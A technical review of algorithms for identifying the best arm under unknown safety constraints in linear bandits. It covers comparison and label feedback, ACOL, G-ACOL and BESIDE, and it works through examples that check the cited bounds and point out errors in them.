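Let q be the probability that the learner ends by declaring arm 1 feasible. Since q depends only on the record, it is the same in both cases. The learner errs with probability 1 − q if costs are low and at least q if they are high, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in one of the cases. This holds for any algorithm and any number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues likewise point out that comparisons can at best rank the arms, without showing where the threshold falls in the ranking.

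### When the model supplies the missing level

As an exception, comparisons do determine feasibility if the cost is linear with no intercept, the differences between the arms' feature vectors span the whole d-dimensional space, and the learner knows the threshold τ on the scale that the link function uses. Repeated comparisons of x and x′ reveal the probability of each answer, and inverting the link gives φᵀ(x′ − x). With d linearly independent differences, the learner can solve for the d weights in φ and check φᵀx against τ for every arm.

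For example, let the three arms be doses of 1, 2 and 3 units, with a cost of φ times the dose. The comparisons in the table give φ = 0.2, so the costs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and every dose is feasible. The model has no intercept, so it excludes the high-cost case, in which the cost is 0.5 + 0.2 × dose. Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of the costs, which comes instead from the assumption that a dose of zero has zero cost. If that assumption is wrong, more comparisons will not reveal the error, because they would be the same in either case.

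A constant feature removes the exception. The doses become (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), so the second entry of every difference is zero and the weight on the constant can take any value without affecting a comparison. An unknown threshold has the same effect because it is equivalent to a constant shift in the constraint. Ordinary features can also add up to a constant. If a manufacturer describes recipes by the percentage of each ingredient, the percentages always total 100, so adding the same number to every weight shifts all costs equally and changes no comparison.

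The condition on scale matters because people's comparisons may be noisier than the model assumes. With a noise scale s, the comparison probability is σ((φᵀx′ − φᵀx)/s), so doubling both s and φ leaves it unchanged. But doubling φ also doubles the three costs to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, leaving only the lowest dose feasible.

### Supplying the level from outside

The most direct remedy is to collect some absolute labels, and Xu and colleagues show that few may be enough. Their algorithm, Rank-Search, compares each arm with random opponents and ranks the arms by how often they win. It then runs a binary search. It labels the middle arm repeatedly until it is clear which side of the threshold the arm is on, then moves to the middle of the half that must contain the boundary. With 1,000 ranked arms, one search labels about ten. The algorithm classifies arms that comparisons clearly separate from the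 boundary without having to label each one, and puts the rest through another round with finer comparisons.

In Xu and colleagues' examples, which have a clear gap around the threshold, the number of labels grows with the square of log K for K arms, while a method without comparisons needs a number at least proportional to K. The guarantee also assumes that every safe arm has a higher average chance of winning a comparison than every unsafe arm.

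Another remedy is to compare arms with a real reference action whose cost equals the threshold, such as a vibration level that a regulator has set as the limit. Each comparison works as a safe-or-unsafe label. A reference with a different known cost also fixes the level if the scale is known. If the reference is known only to be feasible, the learner can approve any safer arm but can't decide about riskier ones.

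The designer can also define safety by differences in cost, such as requiring that a new controller's cost be at most 0.3 higher than the current one's. Adding the same constant to every cost then doesn't change which arms are permitted. Deb and colleagues take this approach, scoring each item by its probability of beating the best one available.

### How much one binary answer tells

Even when answers do bear on the threshold, some are worth much more than others. Let p = σ(m) be the probability of a "safe" label at margin m, and code the answer as Y = 1 for "safe" and Y = 0 for "unsafe". The log-likelihood of the answer is

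Y ln p + (1 − Y) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to m simplifies to Y − p. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer locates m, is the variance of this derivative:

I(m) = p(1 − p).

| Margin m | Probability of "safe" | Information per answer | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
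| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 226 |

The last column uses the approximation that a margin estimated from n answers has variance 1/(n·p(1 − p)). The same formula applies to comparisons if m is the difference between two costs, so the learner gets the most information from pairs that people find hard to tell apart.

Near the boundary, reducing an impression to yes or no loses little information. Suppose a person forms an impression of the margin with logistic noise and reports only whether it is positive. The full impression would carry information of 1/3. The binary answer keeps three quarters of that at a margin of 0 but only about a twentieth at a margin of 4. Finer grades recover some of the lost information. If the person's grades also have cutoffs 2 above and 2 below the threshold, and the learner knows them, the information at a margin of 2 rises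 from 0.105 to about 0.27.

An arm with a large margin is easy to classify as safe or unsafe, even though its labels reveal little about the size of the margin. At an error rate of 5%, a sequential test needs roughly five labels for an arm with a margin of 4, because almost all of them will agree, and about a hundred for an arm with a margin of 0.5. The missing information matters when the learner uses answers about one arm to estimate the costs of others, because that requires knowing the size of the margin.

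How far a run's cost is above or below the limit also matters when the limit applies to an average. Li and colleagues study sequences of actions in which one failure leads to more, so a few runs have very high costs. They argue that a Bradley-Terry model trained on people's answers tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs and so underestimates the average. Suppose two runs are each 1 below the limit and a third is 4 above it, and the model gets the first two right but puts the third only 1 above. It labels every run correctly, but its average is 0.33 below the limit when the true average is 0.67 above. Li and colleagues correct for this by training the model to put unsafe runs above the limit by an added margin. They prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, but not that the tail matches the true one. Whether it does depends on the margin chosen.

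### The factor κ

With binary answers, each term xxᵀ in the design matrix has an additional factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown weights. The usual workaround is to replace every p(1 − p) with its smallest possible value, κ. Deb and colleagues assume that no two utilities differ by more than B, which gives κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)). The radius of their confidence set contains the factor 1/κ.

For B = 2, 1/κ is about 9.5. For B = 4 it is about 57, and since the number of queries needed to reach a given width grows with the square of the radius, the bound on that number grows by a factor of about 3,200. Much of this is a product of the proof, which combines the lowest possible slope with the highest possible noise. These can't occur together, because an answer with a probability near 0 or 1 has a low slope and also varies little. If every answer really had slope κ, the necessary number of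 queries would grow by a factor of about 57. (Some authors use κ for the largest inverse slope, which is 1/κ here, so a large κ in one paper can mean the same as a small κ in another.)

### Comparisons can match ratings for optimisation

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner looking for the best action can largely avoid this factor. For utilities between −5 and 5, the inverse slope can exceed 22,000, but it is only 4 when two actions are equally good. In each round, the algorithm repeatedly chooses the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. It makes these choices without using the answers from that round, so the narrower confidence intervals for fixed queries apply. It then drops every action that another action very probably beats. The remaining actions become closer in utility, so comparisons between them approach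 a coin toss, where each answer carries the most information.

With linear utilities, the algorithm needs on the order of d·ln(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to find an action that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε. For one family of nonlinear utilities, the number of comparisons matches a known lower bound for numerical feedback, again up to logarithmic factors. Kayal and colleagues conclude from this match that comparisons and numerical scores require the same order of samples. They call this justification informal because the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a different noise distribution. Their experiments don't test the conclusion, because they compare the algorithm with another comparison-based method.

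The result is about finding the best action, which depends only on differences in utility. Adding 0.5 to every utility leaves the best action unchanged, but adding 0.5 to every cost can make every arm infeasible. If the method were applied to safety, it would find the safest arm without showing whether that arm is safe enough. Absolute labels on that arm would then show whether any arm is feasible, but finding the best feasible arm would still require labels on arms closer to the safety threshold.

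### Directional corrections

A person watching a robot can also correct it while it moves. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns a constraint from the direction of such corrections, such as "left" or "up", and ignores their strength. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), in which it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. A plan is safe if its margin m, a linear function of d unknown weights, is positive. The robot minimises J − γ ln m, where J is the cost of the task, such as energy or distance from the target. The penalty −γ ln m grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

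Each correction gives two inequalities. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a correction lowers the penalised objective under the true weights. If moving in the corrected direction changes J at rate J′ and the margin at rate m′, this means that J′ − γm′/m ≤ 0. Multiplying by m gives

m·J′ − γm′ ≤ 0,

which is linear in the weights because m and m′ both are. They also assume that people step in before the robot becomes unsafe, which gives m > 0. That inequality acts as an absolute label without noise. On a graph of possible weights, each inequality cuts along a straight line (or a flat surface if there are more than two weights), and the learner discards everything on the wrong side.

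The robot always plans with the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining set. Its plan is optimal for those weights, so no small change of direction improves the objective, and the first inequality holds with equality there. The cut therefore passes through the centre and removes at least a fraction 1/d of the volume. If the starting set has volume V₀ and contains a ball of acceptable weights with radius ρ, the number of corrections N is at most

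ln(V₀ / (v·ρᵈ)) / (−ln(1 − 1/d)), rounded up,

where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. More cuts would leave less volume than the ball occupies.

In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, V₀ was 64 and ρ was 0.02, which gives a bound of 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues give 17.28, apparently because they left π out of the area of the disc. Over 50 runs, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the strength of the corrections. Halving ρ raises the bound by only two corrections with two weights, but by about 270 with 20 weights. With noisy labels, halving the safety gap roughly quadruples the number of queries. The scaling differs because the bound is derived on the assumption that every cut is correct.

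People make mistakes, and one wrong correction can permanently rule out the true weights. Fifteen participants taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in both games, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. With a real arm that poured water while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections. Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to wrong corrections.

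The drone also succeeded at its task without learning the whole constraint. All its targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned boundary matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate.

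## Choosing constraint queries when the reward is known

If the learner knows every arm's reward, its queries only have to establish that the arm it returns is feasible and that every arm with a higher reward is infeasible. For example, a manufacturer who knows the calories in every recipe can sort the recipes by calories and look for the first one that enough customers like.

Suppose there are three arms that share no features, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). To simplify the formulas, we subtract the threshold from every cost, so an arm is feasible when φᵀx ≤ 0.

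| Arm | Reward | Cost relative to threshold | Feasible? | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.5 | No | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | Yes | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.01 | Yes | 10,000 |

Arm 2 is the best feasible arm. To prove this, the learner has to show that arm 1 is above the threshold and arm 2 is below it. The learner never needs to classify arm 3, which is so close to the threshold that classifying it would take far more queries than the other two together.

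### The nearest problem with a different answer

Lindner and colleagues determine how many queries any method needs by comparing the true problem with one that has the same arms and rewards but slightly different constraint weights, which change the best feasible arm. A reliable learner has to tell the two problems apart, which takes many queries if they produce nearly the same answers.

Let the noise be normal with variance 1, and let the second problem have weights φ + Δ. The answer to a query of arm x then has mean φᵀx in the first problem and φᵀx + Δᵀx in the second. If the first problem is the true one, each such answer raises the log-likelihood ratio in its favour by (Δᵀx)²/2 on average. After N queries in proportions λ, the average evidence is

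(N/2)·ΔᵀA_λΔ, where A_λ is the sum of λ(x)·xxᵀ over all arms.

A learner that errs with probability at most δ must return x* with probability at least 1 − δ in the first problem and at most δ in the second. By a standard inequality, it can do this only if the average evidence is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). The expected number of queries therefore satisfies

N ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) / (ΔᵀA_λΔ).

The best feasible arm changes if x* becomes infeasible or if an arm with a higher reward becomes feasible. Either way, some arm x has to reach the threshold, so Δᵀx must equal −φᵀx (or go very slightly beyond it). Among all the changes Δ that achieve this, the hardest to detect is a multiple of A_λ⁻¹x, for which

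ΔᵀA_λΔ = (φᵀx)² / (xᵀA_λ⁻¹x).

Putting this into the bound gives N ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · xᵀA_λ⁻¹x/(φᵀx)². The inequality must hold for x* and for every arm with a higher reward, so the arm with the largest ratio determines the number of queries. A good design keeps that largest ratio small. Lindner and colleagues call the smallest value that any design can achieve

H_CLB = min over λ of the max, over arms with θᵀx ≥ θᵀx*, of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x / (φᵀx)².

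After N queries, the estimated cost of arm x has variance xᵀA_λ⁻¹x/N. At δ = 0.05, the bound therefore requires every relevant arm's standard error to be at most its safety gap divided by 2.06.

In the three-arm example, xᵀA_λ⁻¹x is 1/λ for an arm that receives a share λ of the queries. The largest ratio is minimized when the relevant arms have equal ratios, so each gets a share proportional to 1/gap². Then H_CLB is 4 + 25 = 29. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 123 queries, 17 of arm 1 and 106 of arm 2. If the learner had to classify every arm, the sum would be 4 + 25 + 10,000 = 10,029, and the bound would be about 42,500 queries.

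Lindner and colleagues also show that H_CLB is never larger than d/C², where C is the smallest safety gap of any arm. The bound follows from replacing every gap with C and applying a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, by which some design keeps xᵀA_λ⁻¹x at or below d for all arms. The bound can be far too high, because the arm with the smallest gap may be irrelevant. In the example, it is 3/0.01² = 30,000, about a thousand times H_CLB.

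With d linearly independent arms, H_CLB reaches the limit of d/C² only if the arms have equal gaps and the only feasible one has the lowest reward, so that the learner has to check them all. They say that it is enough, for example, for all arms to be linearly independent and have the same constraint value. But if d such arms were all feasible, the learner would only have to prove that the one with the highest reward is feasible, and H_CLB would be 1/C².

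### Adaptive Constraint Learning

The learner can't calculate the best design, because the formula contains the costs it is trying to learn. The main algorithm that Lindner and colleagues propose, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), instead keeps a set U of arms that could still be the answer and concentrates on those. At the start, U contains all K arms. Round t has five steps:

1. Choose the design λ that makes the largest value of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x among the arms in U as small as possible. Let v be that value.
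2. Make N_t = 2^(2t+3) · ln(K/δ_t) · v queries in these proportions, where δ_t = δ²/t². A rounding procedure turns the proportions into whole numbers, which may require slightly more queries.
3. Estimate φ from this round's answers alone, and calculate a confidence interval for the cost of each arm.
4. Remove an arm from U if its interval lies wholly above the threshold, because it is infeasible. If the interval lies wholly at or below the threshold, move the arm to a list of feasible arms. Also remove every arm whose reward is lower than the best on that list.
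5. If U is empty, stop and return the listed arm with the highest reward. Otherwise, start the next round.

Each round uses enough queries, N_t, to halve the half-width √(2 ln(K/δ_t)·v/N_t). The half-width is 1/2^(t+1), which is 0.25 after the first round and 0.125 after the second. The design in step 1 may also include arms that have already left U. If cost is proportional to dose, for example, querying a ten-unit dose gives a hundred times as much information about the cost per unit as querying a one-unit dose, so the ten-unit dose may be worth querying even after the learner has ruled it out.

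For the three-arm example at δ = 0.05, assume that every estimate happens to equal the true cost:

| Round | Queries | Interval for arm 1 | Interval for arm 2 | Interval for arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 of each arm | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.05 | −0.26 to 0.24 |
| 2 | 1,085 each of arms 2 and 3 | (already removed) | −0.325 to −0.075 | −0.135 to 0.115 |

After the first round, ACOL removes arm 1 as infeasible. After the second, it lists arm 2 as feasible and removes arm 3 because its reward is lower than arm 2's, although the interval for arm 3 still includes the threshold. ACOL stops after 2,851 queries and returns arm 2. To classify arm 3 as well, it would need four more rounds and about 459,000 more queries.

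### Where the extra queries go

The total of 2,851 queries is still about 23 times the lower bound. Nearly half of them, 1,312, go to arm 3. ACOL must also discard the answers from the first round to use the narrower intervals for fixed queries.

Another part of the excess comes from the values of δ_t. With δ_t = δ²/t², the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most 0.4%, although the user allowed 5%. Dividing the full 5% among the rounds, with δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²), would reduce the total in the example from 2,851 to about 1,970.

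The learner can always identify one relevant arm, even though it can't identify the whole relevant set without knowing x*. If the intervals are correct, the uncertain arm with the highest reward is relevant. Every arm with a higher reward has already turned out to be infeasible, so this arm is either x* or one the learner must rule out. This qualifies Lindner and colleagues' argument that no practical algorithm can be expected to query only relevant arms, since the learner doesn't know x* in advance.

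A learner could therefore work down the ranking, testing arm 1 until it is clearly infeasible and then arm 2 until it is clearly feasible. With ACOL's round lengths, this would take 1,539 queries in the example, none of them on arm 3. But arms often share features, so one set of queries might show whether each of ten arms is feasible, and a learner that considers only the top arm may miss that set.

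### What ACOL guarantees

ACOL returns the best feasible arm with probability at least 1 − δ. For any set of arms S, let H(S) be the quantity obtained by replacing the relevant arms in the definition of H_CLB with S. Leaving out the allowance for rounding, the upper bound on the number of queries is

N ≤ 8 ln(K·r²/δ²) · (H(U₁) + … + H(U_r)) + r,

where U_t is the uncertain set in round t and r is log₂(1/C), rounded up. (The constant 8 is somewhat too low, because the proof credits the arms at the start of a round with the precision they reach only at its end. If no cost is more than 1 from the threshold, correcting this raises the constant by at most a factor of four.)

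This upper bound can exceed the lower bound by much more than constants and logarithms, because U may contain arms that later turn out to be irrelevant. In the example, H(U₁) is 10,029 and H(U₂) is 10,025, so the bound is about 1.8 million queries, while the run took 2,851. Nearly all of the 1.8 million are for resolving arm 3, which ACOL removes without resolving. A simpler form of the bound replaces each U_t with the full set of arms and gives about 6.2 million.

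In their conference slides, Lindner and colleagues show the simpler form next to the lower bound and call the guarantee tight. It is tight in the worst case, where both bounds are of order d/C² up to logarithmic factors, but in the three-arm example the main terms differ by a factor of 346. *Learning to Explore With Lagrangians For Bandits Under Unknown Constraints* proposes two later algorithms, LATS and LAGEX, which track a lower bound of this kind while using an optimistic estimate of the feasible set. The upper bound for LAGEX is asymptotically optimal, and that of LATS is optimal up to constants that depend on the constraints.

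### The square root in the interval formula

The printed formula for ACOL's intervals mistakenly takes a square root twice, so code that follows it would compute the wrong widths. Lindner and colleagues define β = √(2 ln(K/δ)) and then give the half-width as √β·√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The correct half-width is β·√(xᵀA⁻¹x), because their proof of ACOL's guarantee takes the root only once, as does Lattimore's formula for fixed queries in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*.

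With three arms and δ = 0.05, the correct reading gives intervals that extend 2.86 standard errors on each side, while the printed one gives 1.69. If the errors are normal and independent, the narrower intervals miss at least one of the three true costs about 25% of the time, instead of the 5% the user allowed. The formula for adaptive queries has the same mistake.

The logarithm should also contain 2K instead of K, because an estimate can be too high or too low. This makes no practical difference for ACOL, because even when doubled, its error probabilities add up to less than δ for any δ up to about 0.3.

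### The greedy version

ACOL can't stop in the middle of a round, even if the answers are already clear. Greedy Adaptive Constraint Learning (G-ACOL) updates its estimate after every answer and removes arms by the same criteria as ACOL. It then queries the arm in U with the largest xᵀA⁻¹x. It keeps all its data and stops as soon as U is empty.

G-ACOL wastes less data than ACOL but has a weaker guarantee. Earlier answers affect its later queries, so it needs the confidence set of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which is wider by a factor of √d.

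Lattimore proves that the wider intervals can't be improved in general, at least when measurements arrive continuously instead of one at a time. In his construction, all weights are zero with probability ½; otherwise, the first weight is 1 and the others are random. A statistician has to estimate the first weight. At every moment, the adaptive rule chooses the first feature so that the predicted response, given the current estimate of the other weights, is zero, as it would be if all weights were zero. The statistician therefore never learns from the data which case is true, and the best estimate of the first weight remains ½.

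As the design matrix grows, the formula for fixed queries would imply ever greater precision. Relative to that apparent precision, the squared error grows in proportion to d·ln(n/d), where n is the length of the experiment. Lattimore's experiments suggest that the same limit applies in discrete time. The problem is milder with a single weight, and *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* shows that a logarithmic loss is unavoidable only with two or more weights.

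G-ACOL adapts much less than Lattimore's construction. The matrix A depends only on which arms the learner has queried, so the answers affect the next query only when they remove an arm from U. The proven intervals allow for any kind of adaptation, so they may be wider than G-ACOL needs. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* calls for estimators whose precision depends on the degree of adaptivity, and a result of this kind for G-ACOL might recover part of the loss.

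### Experiments on synthetic problems

Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithms on two families of artificial problems, with δ = 0.05, normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 30 random seeds. These are the main methods they compared:

| Method | Intervals | What it queries |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | For fixed queries | The best design for the true φ, which it knows |
| Uniform | For fixed queries | All arms equally |
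| G-Allocation | For fixed queries | The design that minimises the largest variance over all arms |
| ACOL | For fixed queries | The same, but only for arms in U |
| Greedy MaxVar | For adaptive queries | The most uncertain of all arms |
| G-ACOL | For adaptive queries | The most uncertain arm in U |
| MaxRew-U | For adaptive queries | The highest-reward arm in U |

The first family tests whether a method ignores irrelevant features. The cost threshold is 1. Each of the first d − 1 arms has its own feature, a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The last two arms share the remaining feature. One has reward and cost 1 − g and is the best feasible arm, while the other has reward and cost 1 + g and is infeasible. Querying either one gives information about both, so H_CLB is 1/g² regardless of d. G-Allocation spreads its queries over all d features, so its figure is d/g². With g = 0.05, H_CLB is 400,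 while the figure for G-Allocation is 4,000 with ten features and 16,000 with forty.

In the experiments, G-Allocation and uniform querying needed more queries as irrelevant features were added. Lindner and colleagues report no increase for ACOL, but the round-length formula implies a modest one. ACOL can't yet exclude irrelevant arms in the first round, so the length of that round grows with the number of features, d. Going from ten features to forty should raise the total number of queries by about 40%, which is hard to see on a logarithmic chart that spans several powers of ten.

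In the second family, the arms are random points on a d-dimensional unit sphere, and the reward vector is also random. Lindner and colleagues set φ = xᵢ − xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two arms closest to each other. The threshold lies midway between them, so xᵢ is just infeasible and xⱼ is just feasible. They varied the number of arms with the dimension fixed at 30, and the dimension with the number of arms fixed at 30. The results varied much more between seeds than in the first family. One likely reason is that the reward vector is independent of the constraint, so the close pair matters only in some problems.

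Every method found the right arm in both families. Among those with proven intervals, the oracle generally needed the fewest queries. ACOL came close and always needed fewer than G-Allocation and uniform querying. In rare cases ACOL beat the oracle, mostly because the two used different round lengths. G-ACOL with proven intervals needed more queries than ACOL, as expected from the extra factor of √d.

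### Tuned intervals

Lindner and colleagues also replaced the theoretical β with a constant, 1/4, which they chose after slight tuning on the first family. This reduced the number of queries by several orders of magnitude, and the methods still always found the right arm. In the main text, they call G-ACOL the most efficient of the tuned methods, but their chart leaves out MaxRew-U. In the appendix, tuned MaxRew-U needs fewer queries than G-ACOL on the unit sphere, though G-ACOL does as well or better in the other environments. Querying a random arm from U also worked quite well in some cases. In these problems, much of the benefit seems to come from restricting queries to U, while the rule for choosing among the uncertain arms helps less consistently.

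The tuned intervals may have been more cautious than they look. With β = 1/4, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.5·√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The noise has standard deviation 0.05, so the standard error is only 0.05·√(xᵀA⁻¹x), and the interval extends ten standard errors to each side. If the program used the formula as printed, much of the gain would come from no longer treating the noise as if it had a scale of 1. That correction alone divides the number of queries by 400, and the proof still holds if the noise level is known.

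Thirty correct runs out of thirty also can't establish an error rate below 5%, because a method with a 9% error rate would make no errors in thirty independent runs about 6% of the time.

### Yes-or-no answers in the driving simulator

In the driving simulator, where Lindner and colleagues also compared constraints with penalties, each arm is a precomputed controller and each query returns a binary answer. They scale the features so that every constraint value lies between −1 and 1, with the threshold at 0, and code the answers as −1 and 1. The probability of the answer 1 is

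(φᵀx + 1)/2.

The average answer is therefore φᵀx, so ACOL and its proof apply unchanged. The main text uses a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent if the threshold is also converted. In this model, the probability is linear in the constraint value, unlike in the logistic model.

The scaling also shrinks the safety gaps. Suppose the worst controller exceeds the limit by 5 and the closest relevant one is 0.05 from the limit. Dividing by 5 reduces the closest controller's gap to 0.01, so its 1/gap² is 10,000. Since binary answers near the threshold have a standard deviation of almost 1, noise can't be ignored as it might be in the synthetic problems.

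With proven intervals, ACOL was the fastest method in the base scenario but still needed about 10⁵ queries. The charts for the slower methods extend to about 6 million queries in that scenario, 15 million when the car has to pull over, and 100,000 when vehicles block the road. With tuned intervals, ACOL needed about 10³ queries in the base scenario.

Lindner and colleagues tried a range of interval widths and recorded how often each method chose the right controller. Above a certain width, every method chose it in every run. The researchers could find that width because they already knew the right controller, but a car maker learning the constraint from passengers wouldn't know it. A width that works in one scenario may also fail in another with smaller gaps or noisier answers.

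### Asking people

If each answer takes a person ten seconds, 10⁵ answers take about 280 hours and 10³ take just under three. The proven version is feasible for a company with many raters, but hardly for one passenger tuning one car. ACOL has a practical advantage because the designer can send all the questions in a round to many people at once, while G-ACOL as written waits for each answer before asking the next.

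A designer can use tuned intervals to find a promising controller with fewer queries, then test only that controller with a fixed number of new queries, so that the safety of the final choice doesn't depend on the tuning. This test needs no correction for other arms or adaptive choices. At δ = 0.05 and a safety gap of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, it takes about 600 answers if the estimate is accurate, and about 2,400 to allow for an estimate that is off by chance. A controller that passes is feasible with the stated confidence, though the tuned search may have wrongly discarded a better feasible one.

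## Learning the reward and the constraint together

When the reward is also unknown, the learner can no longer rank the arms by reward and test them in order, starting with the highest. It can discard an arm by showing either that the arm is infeasible or that its reward is lower than that of an arm already shown to be feasible. One of these proofs may take thousands of times as many queries as the other.

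The following example has the same structure as one by Camilleri and colleagues, with invented numbers. The three arms share no features.

| Arm | Reward | Cost relative to threshold | 1/(safety gap)² | 1/(reward gap to arm 1)² | Cheaper proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 11 | – | Must be shown feasible |
| 2 | 0.59 | +0.30 | 11 | 10,000 | Infeasible |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.01 | 10,000 | 4 | Worse than arm 1 |

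The number of queries each proof needs is roughly proportional to the figures in the fourth and fifth columns. Arm 2 has almost as high a reward as arm 1 but is clearly infeasible. Arm 3 is almost feasible but has a much lower reward. Using the proof that needs fewer queries for each arm, the figures add up to 11 + 11 + 4 = 26. For a learner that classifies every arm before comparing rewards, the figure for arm 3 is 10,000, and for one that ranks all the rewards first, the figure for arm 2 is 10,000.

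The learner doesn't know in advance which proof needs fewer queries. This hardly matters here, because each query returns both a noisy reward and a noisy constraint value, so the learner can work toward both proofs with the same queries. When arms share features, however, the best queries for one proof may be poor for the other.

### BESIDE

Camilleri and colleagues propose an algorithm called Best Safe Arm Identification (BESIDE), which works in rounds. The first round has a tolerance of 10, and the tolerance halves each round until it is close to the user's ε. The arms the learner can query may differ from the candidates for the final answer. Each round has three phases.

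In the first phase, BESIDE chooses a design for estimating the safety gaps. For each candidate x, it adds up three estimates from the previous round: the safety gap, the amount by which x exceeds the threshold (zero if x seems feasible), and how far x's reward falls below that of the best arm shown to be feasible. It then looks for the design that needs the fewest queries to bring the uncertainty about each candidate's cost below a small fraction of this sum plus the tolerance. A rough estimate of the cost is enough if any of the three estimates is large, because the candidate is then far from the threshold or far behind in reward.

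In the second phase, BESIDE makes these queries and estimates the costs. It draws each query at random from the design λ, so unlike ACOL, it needs no rounding. After querying arm q and receiving the answer y, it computes xᵀA_λ⁻¹q·y for each candidate x. The expected value of qqᵀ is A_λ, so this number has expected value φᵀx. BESIDE then takes a robust average of these numbers for each candidate, which limits the influence of extreme values.

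In the third phase, BESIDE compares rewards. It selects a reference arm r from those it has shown to be feasible, and chooses a second design that reduces (x − r)ᵀA_λ⁻¹(x − r), the variance of the estimated reward difference between x and r. It makes fewer queries for candidates that are clearly infeasible or clearly worse.

After the last round, BESIDE drops every arm that exceeds the threshold by more than ε, compares the rewards of the remaining arms once more and returns the arm with the highest. Camilleri and colleagues prove that BESIDE meets the (ε, δ) guarantee.

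### How many queries BESIDE needs

For one constraint, let g(x) be the safety gap of x and v(x) the amount by which x exceeds the threshold, or zero if it is feasible. Let D_s(x) be the reward that x lacks compared with the best arm that is feasible by a margin of at least s, or zero if x lacks nothing or no such arm exists. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most ln(1/δ) times the sum of two terms, each taken at its largest value over all s ≥ ε:

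safety term = min over λ of the max over x of xᵀA_λ⁻¹x / (g(x) + v(x) + D_s(x) + s)²

optimality term = min over λ of the max over x of (x − x*)ᵀA_λ⁻¹(x − x*) / (v(x) + D_s(x) + s)².

The safety term is the number of samples needed to classify the arms that BESIDE has not ruled out for low reward. The optimality term is the number needed to compare rewards. It doesn't contain g(x), because knowing that an arm is feasible by a wide margin doesn't help show that its reward is too low.

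In the three-arm example, arm 2 has a large v(x) and arm 3 a large D_s(x), so neither of the small gaps matters. But D_s(x) counts only rivals that are feasible by a margin of s. If arm 1 were just 0.01 below the threshold, BESIDE could not use it to rule out arm 3 until it had measured the constraint to about that precision, and arm 3's contribution to the safety term would rise about a hundredfold. Adding a mediocre but clearly feasible arm would prevent this, because BESIDE could use that arm to rule out arm 3 early.

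### Why one design is not enough

BESIDE alternates between a design for costs and a design for differences in reward. Camilleri and colleagues show with two small problems that either design alone can be much too slow.

In both problems, the learner can query (1, 0) and (0, 1), and α is small. In the first problem, the candidates are P = (1/4, 1/2) and Q = (3/4, 1/2 + α). The reward is the first feature and the cost is the second, though the learner doesn't know this. The threshold is 1/2 + α/2, so P is feasible and Q is infeasible, each by α/2. Q has the higher reward, so the learner can rule it out only by showing it is infeasible.

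The difference between the candidates is (1/2, α). If λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of the two queries, the design for differences minimises

1/(4λ₁) + α²/λ₂,

which gives λ₂ = 2α/(1 + 2α). Almost all queries go to the first feature, although the cost of Q depends on the second. The learner needs on the order of 1/α² queries of (0, 1) to measure a gap of α/2, and therefore on the order of 1/α³ in total. An equal split needs only on the order of 1/α². At α = 0.02, the design for differences gives the second feature 3.8% of the queries, so it needs 13 times as many as an equal split. If α is just above 2ε, returning Q counts as an error, and the orders are 1/ε³ for the design for differences and 1/ε² for BESIDE. (The printed proof ends with 1/α⁴, but its own algebra gives 1/α³, which matches the stated result.)

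In the second problem, both candidates are feasible by a wide margin, so only their rewards matter. The candidates are R = (1/2 + α²/2, 0) and S = (1/2, α/2), and the reward is half the first feature, so R is better by α²/4. The design for costs allocates queries to estimate each candidate's value separately. Both candidates consist mostly of the first feature, so the second gets only a fraction of about α of the queries. But when the learner compares the candidates, the first feature nearly cancels, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the weight of the second. At α = 0.1, the design for costs gives the second feature 9% of the queries, while the design for differences gives it 91%. For a tolerance ε slightly smaller than the reward gap, the design for costs needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 queries, compared with 1/ε for BESIDE.

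### Do constraints make the problem harder?

If the learner can query every candidate, BESIDE needs at most on the order of (d/ε²)·(ln(mK) + ln(1/δ)) queries for K arms and m constraints, ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/ε. On the hardest known problems without constraints, K is about 2ᵈ and any method needs on the order of d²/ε² queries. Since ln K is about d there, BESIDE needs the same order of queries. Camilleri and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, finding the best safe arm is no harder than finding the best arm without constraints.

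This compares the hardest problems of each kind, and a constraint can still make an easy problem hard. With two separate arms that earn 0.6 and 0.1, a learner without a constraint only has to detect a difference of 0.5. With a constraint, if the better arm is 0.01 below the threshold, the learner must detect a difference of 0.01, which takes about 2,500 times as many queries. The number of constraints, m, enters only through ln m because one query is assumed to return all m costs. That assumption often fails when each constraint requires its own test.

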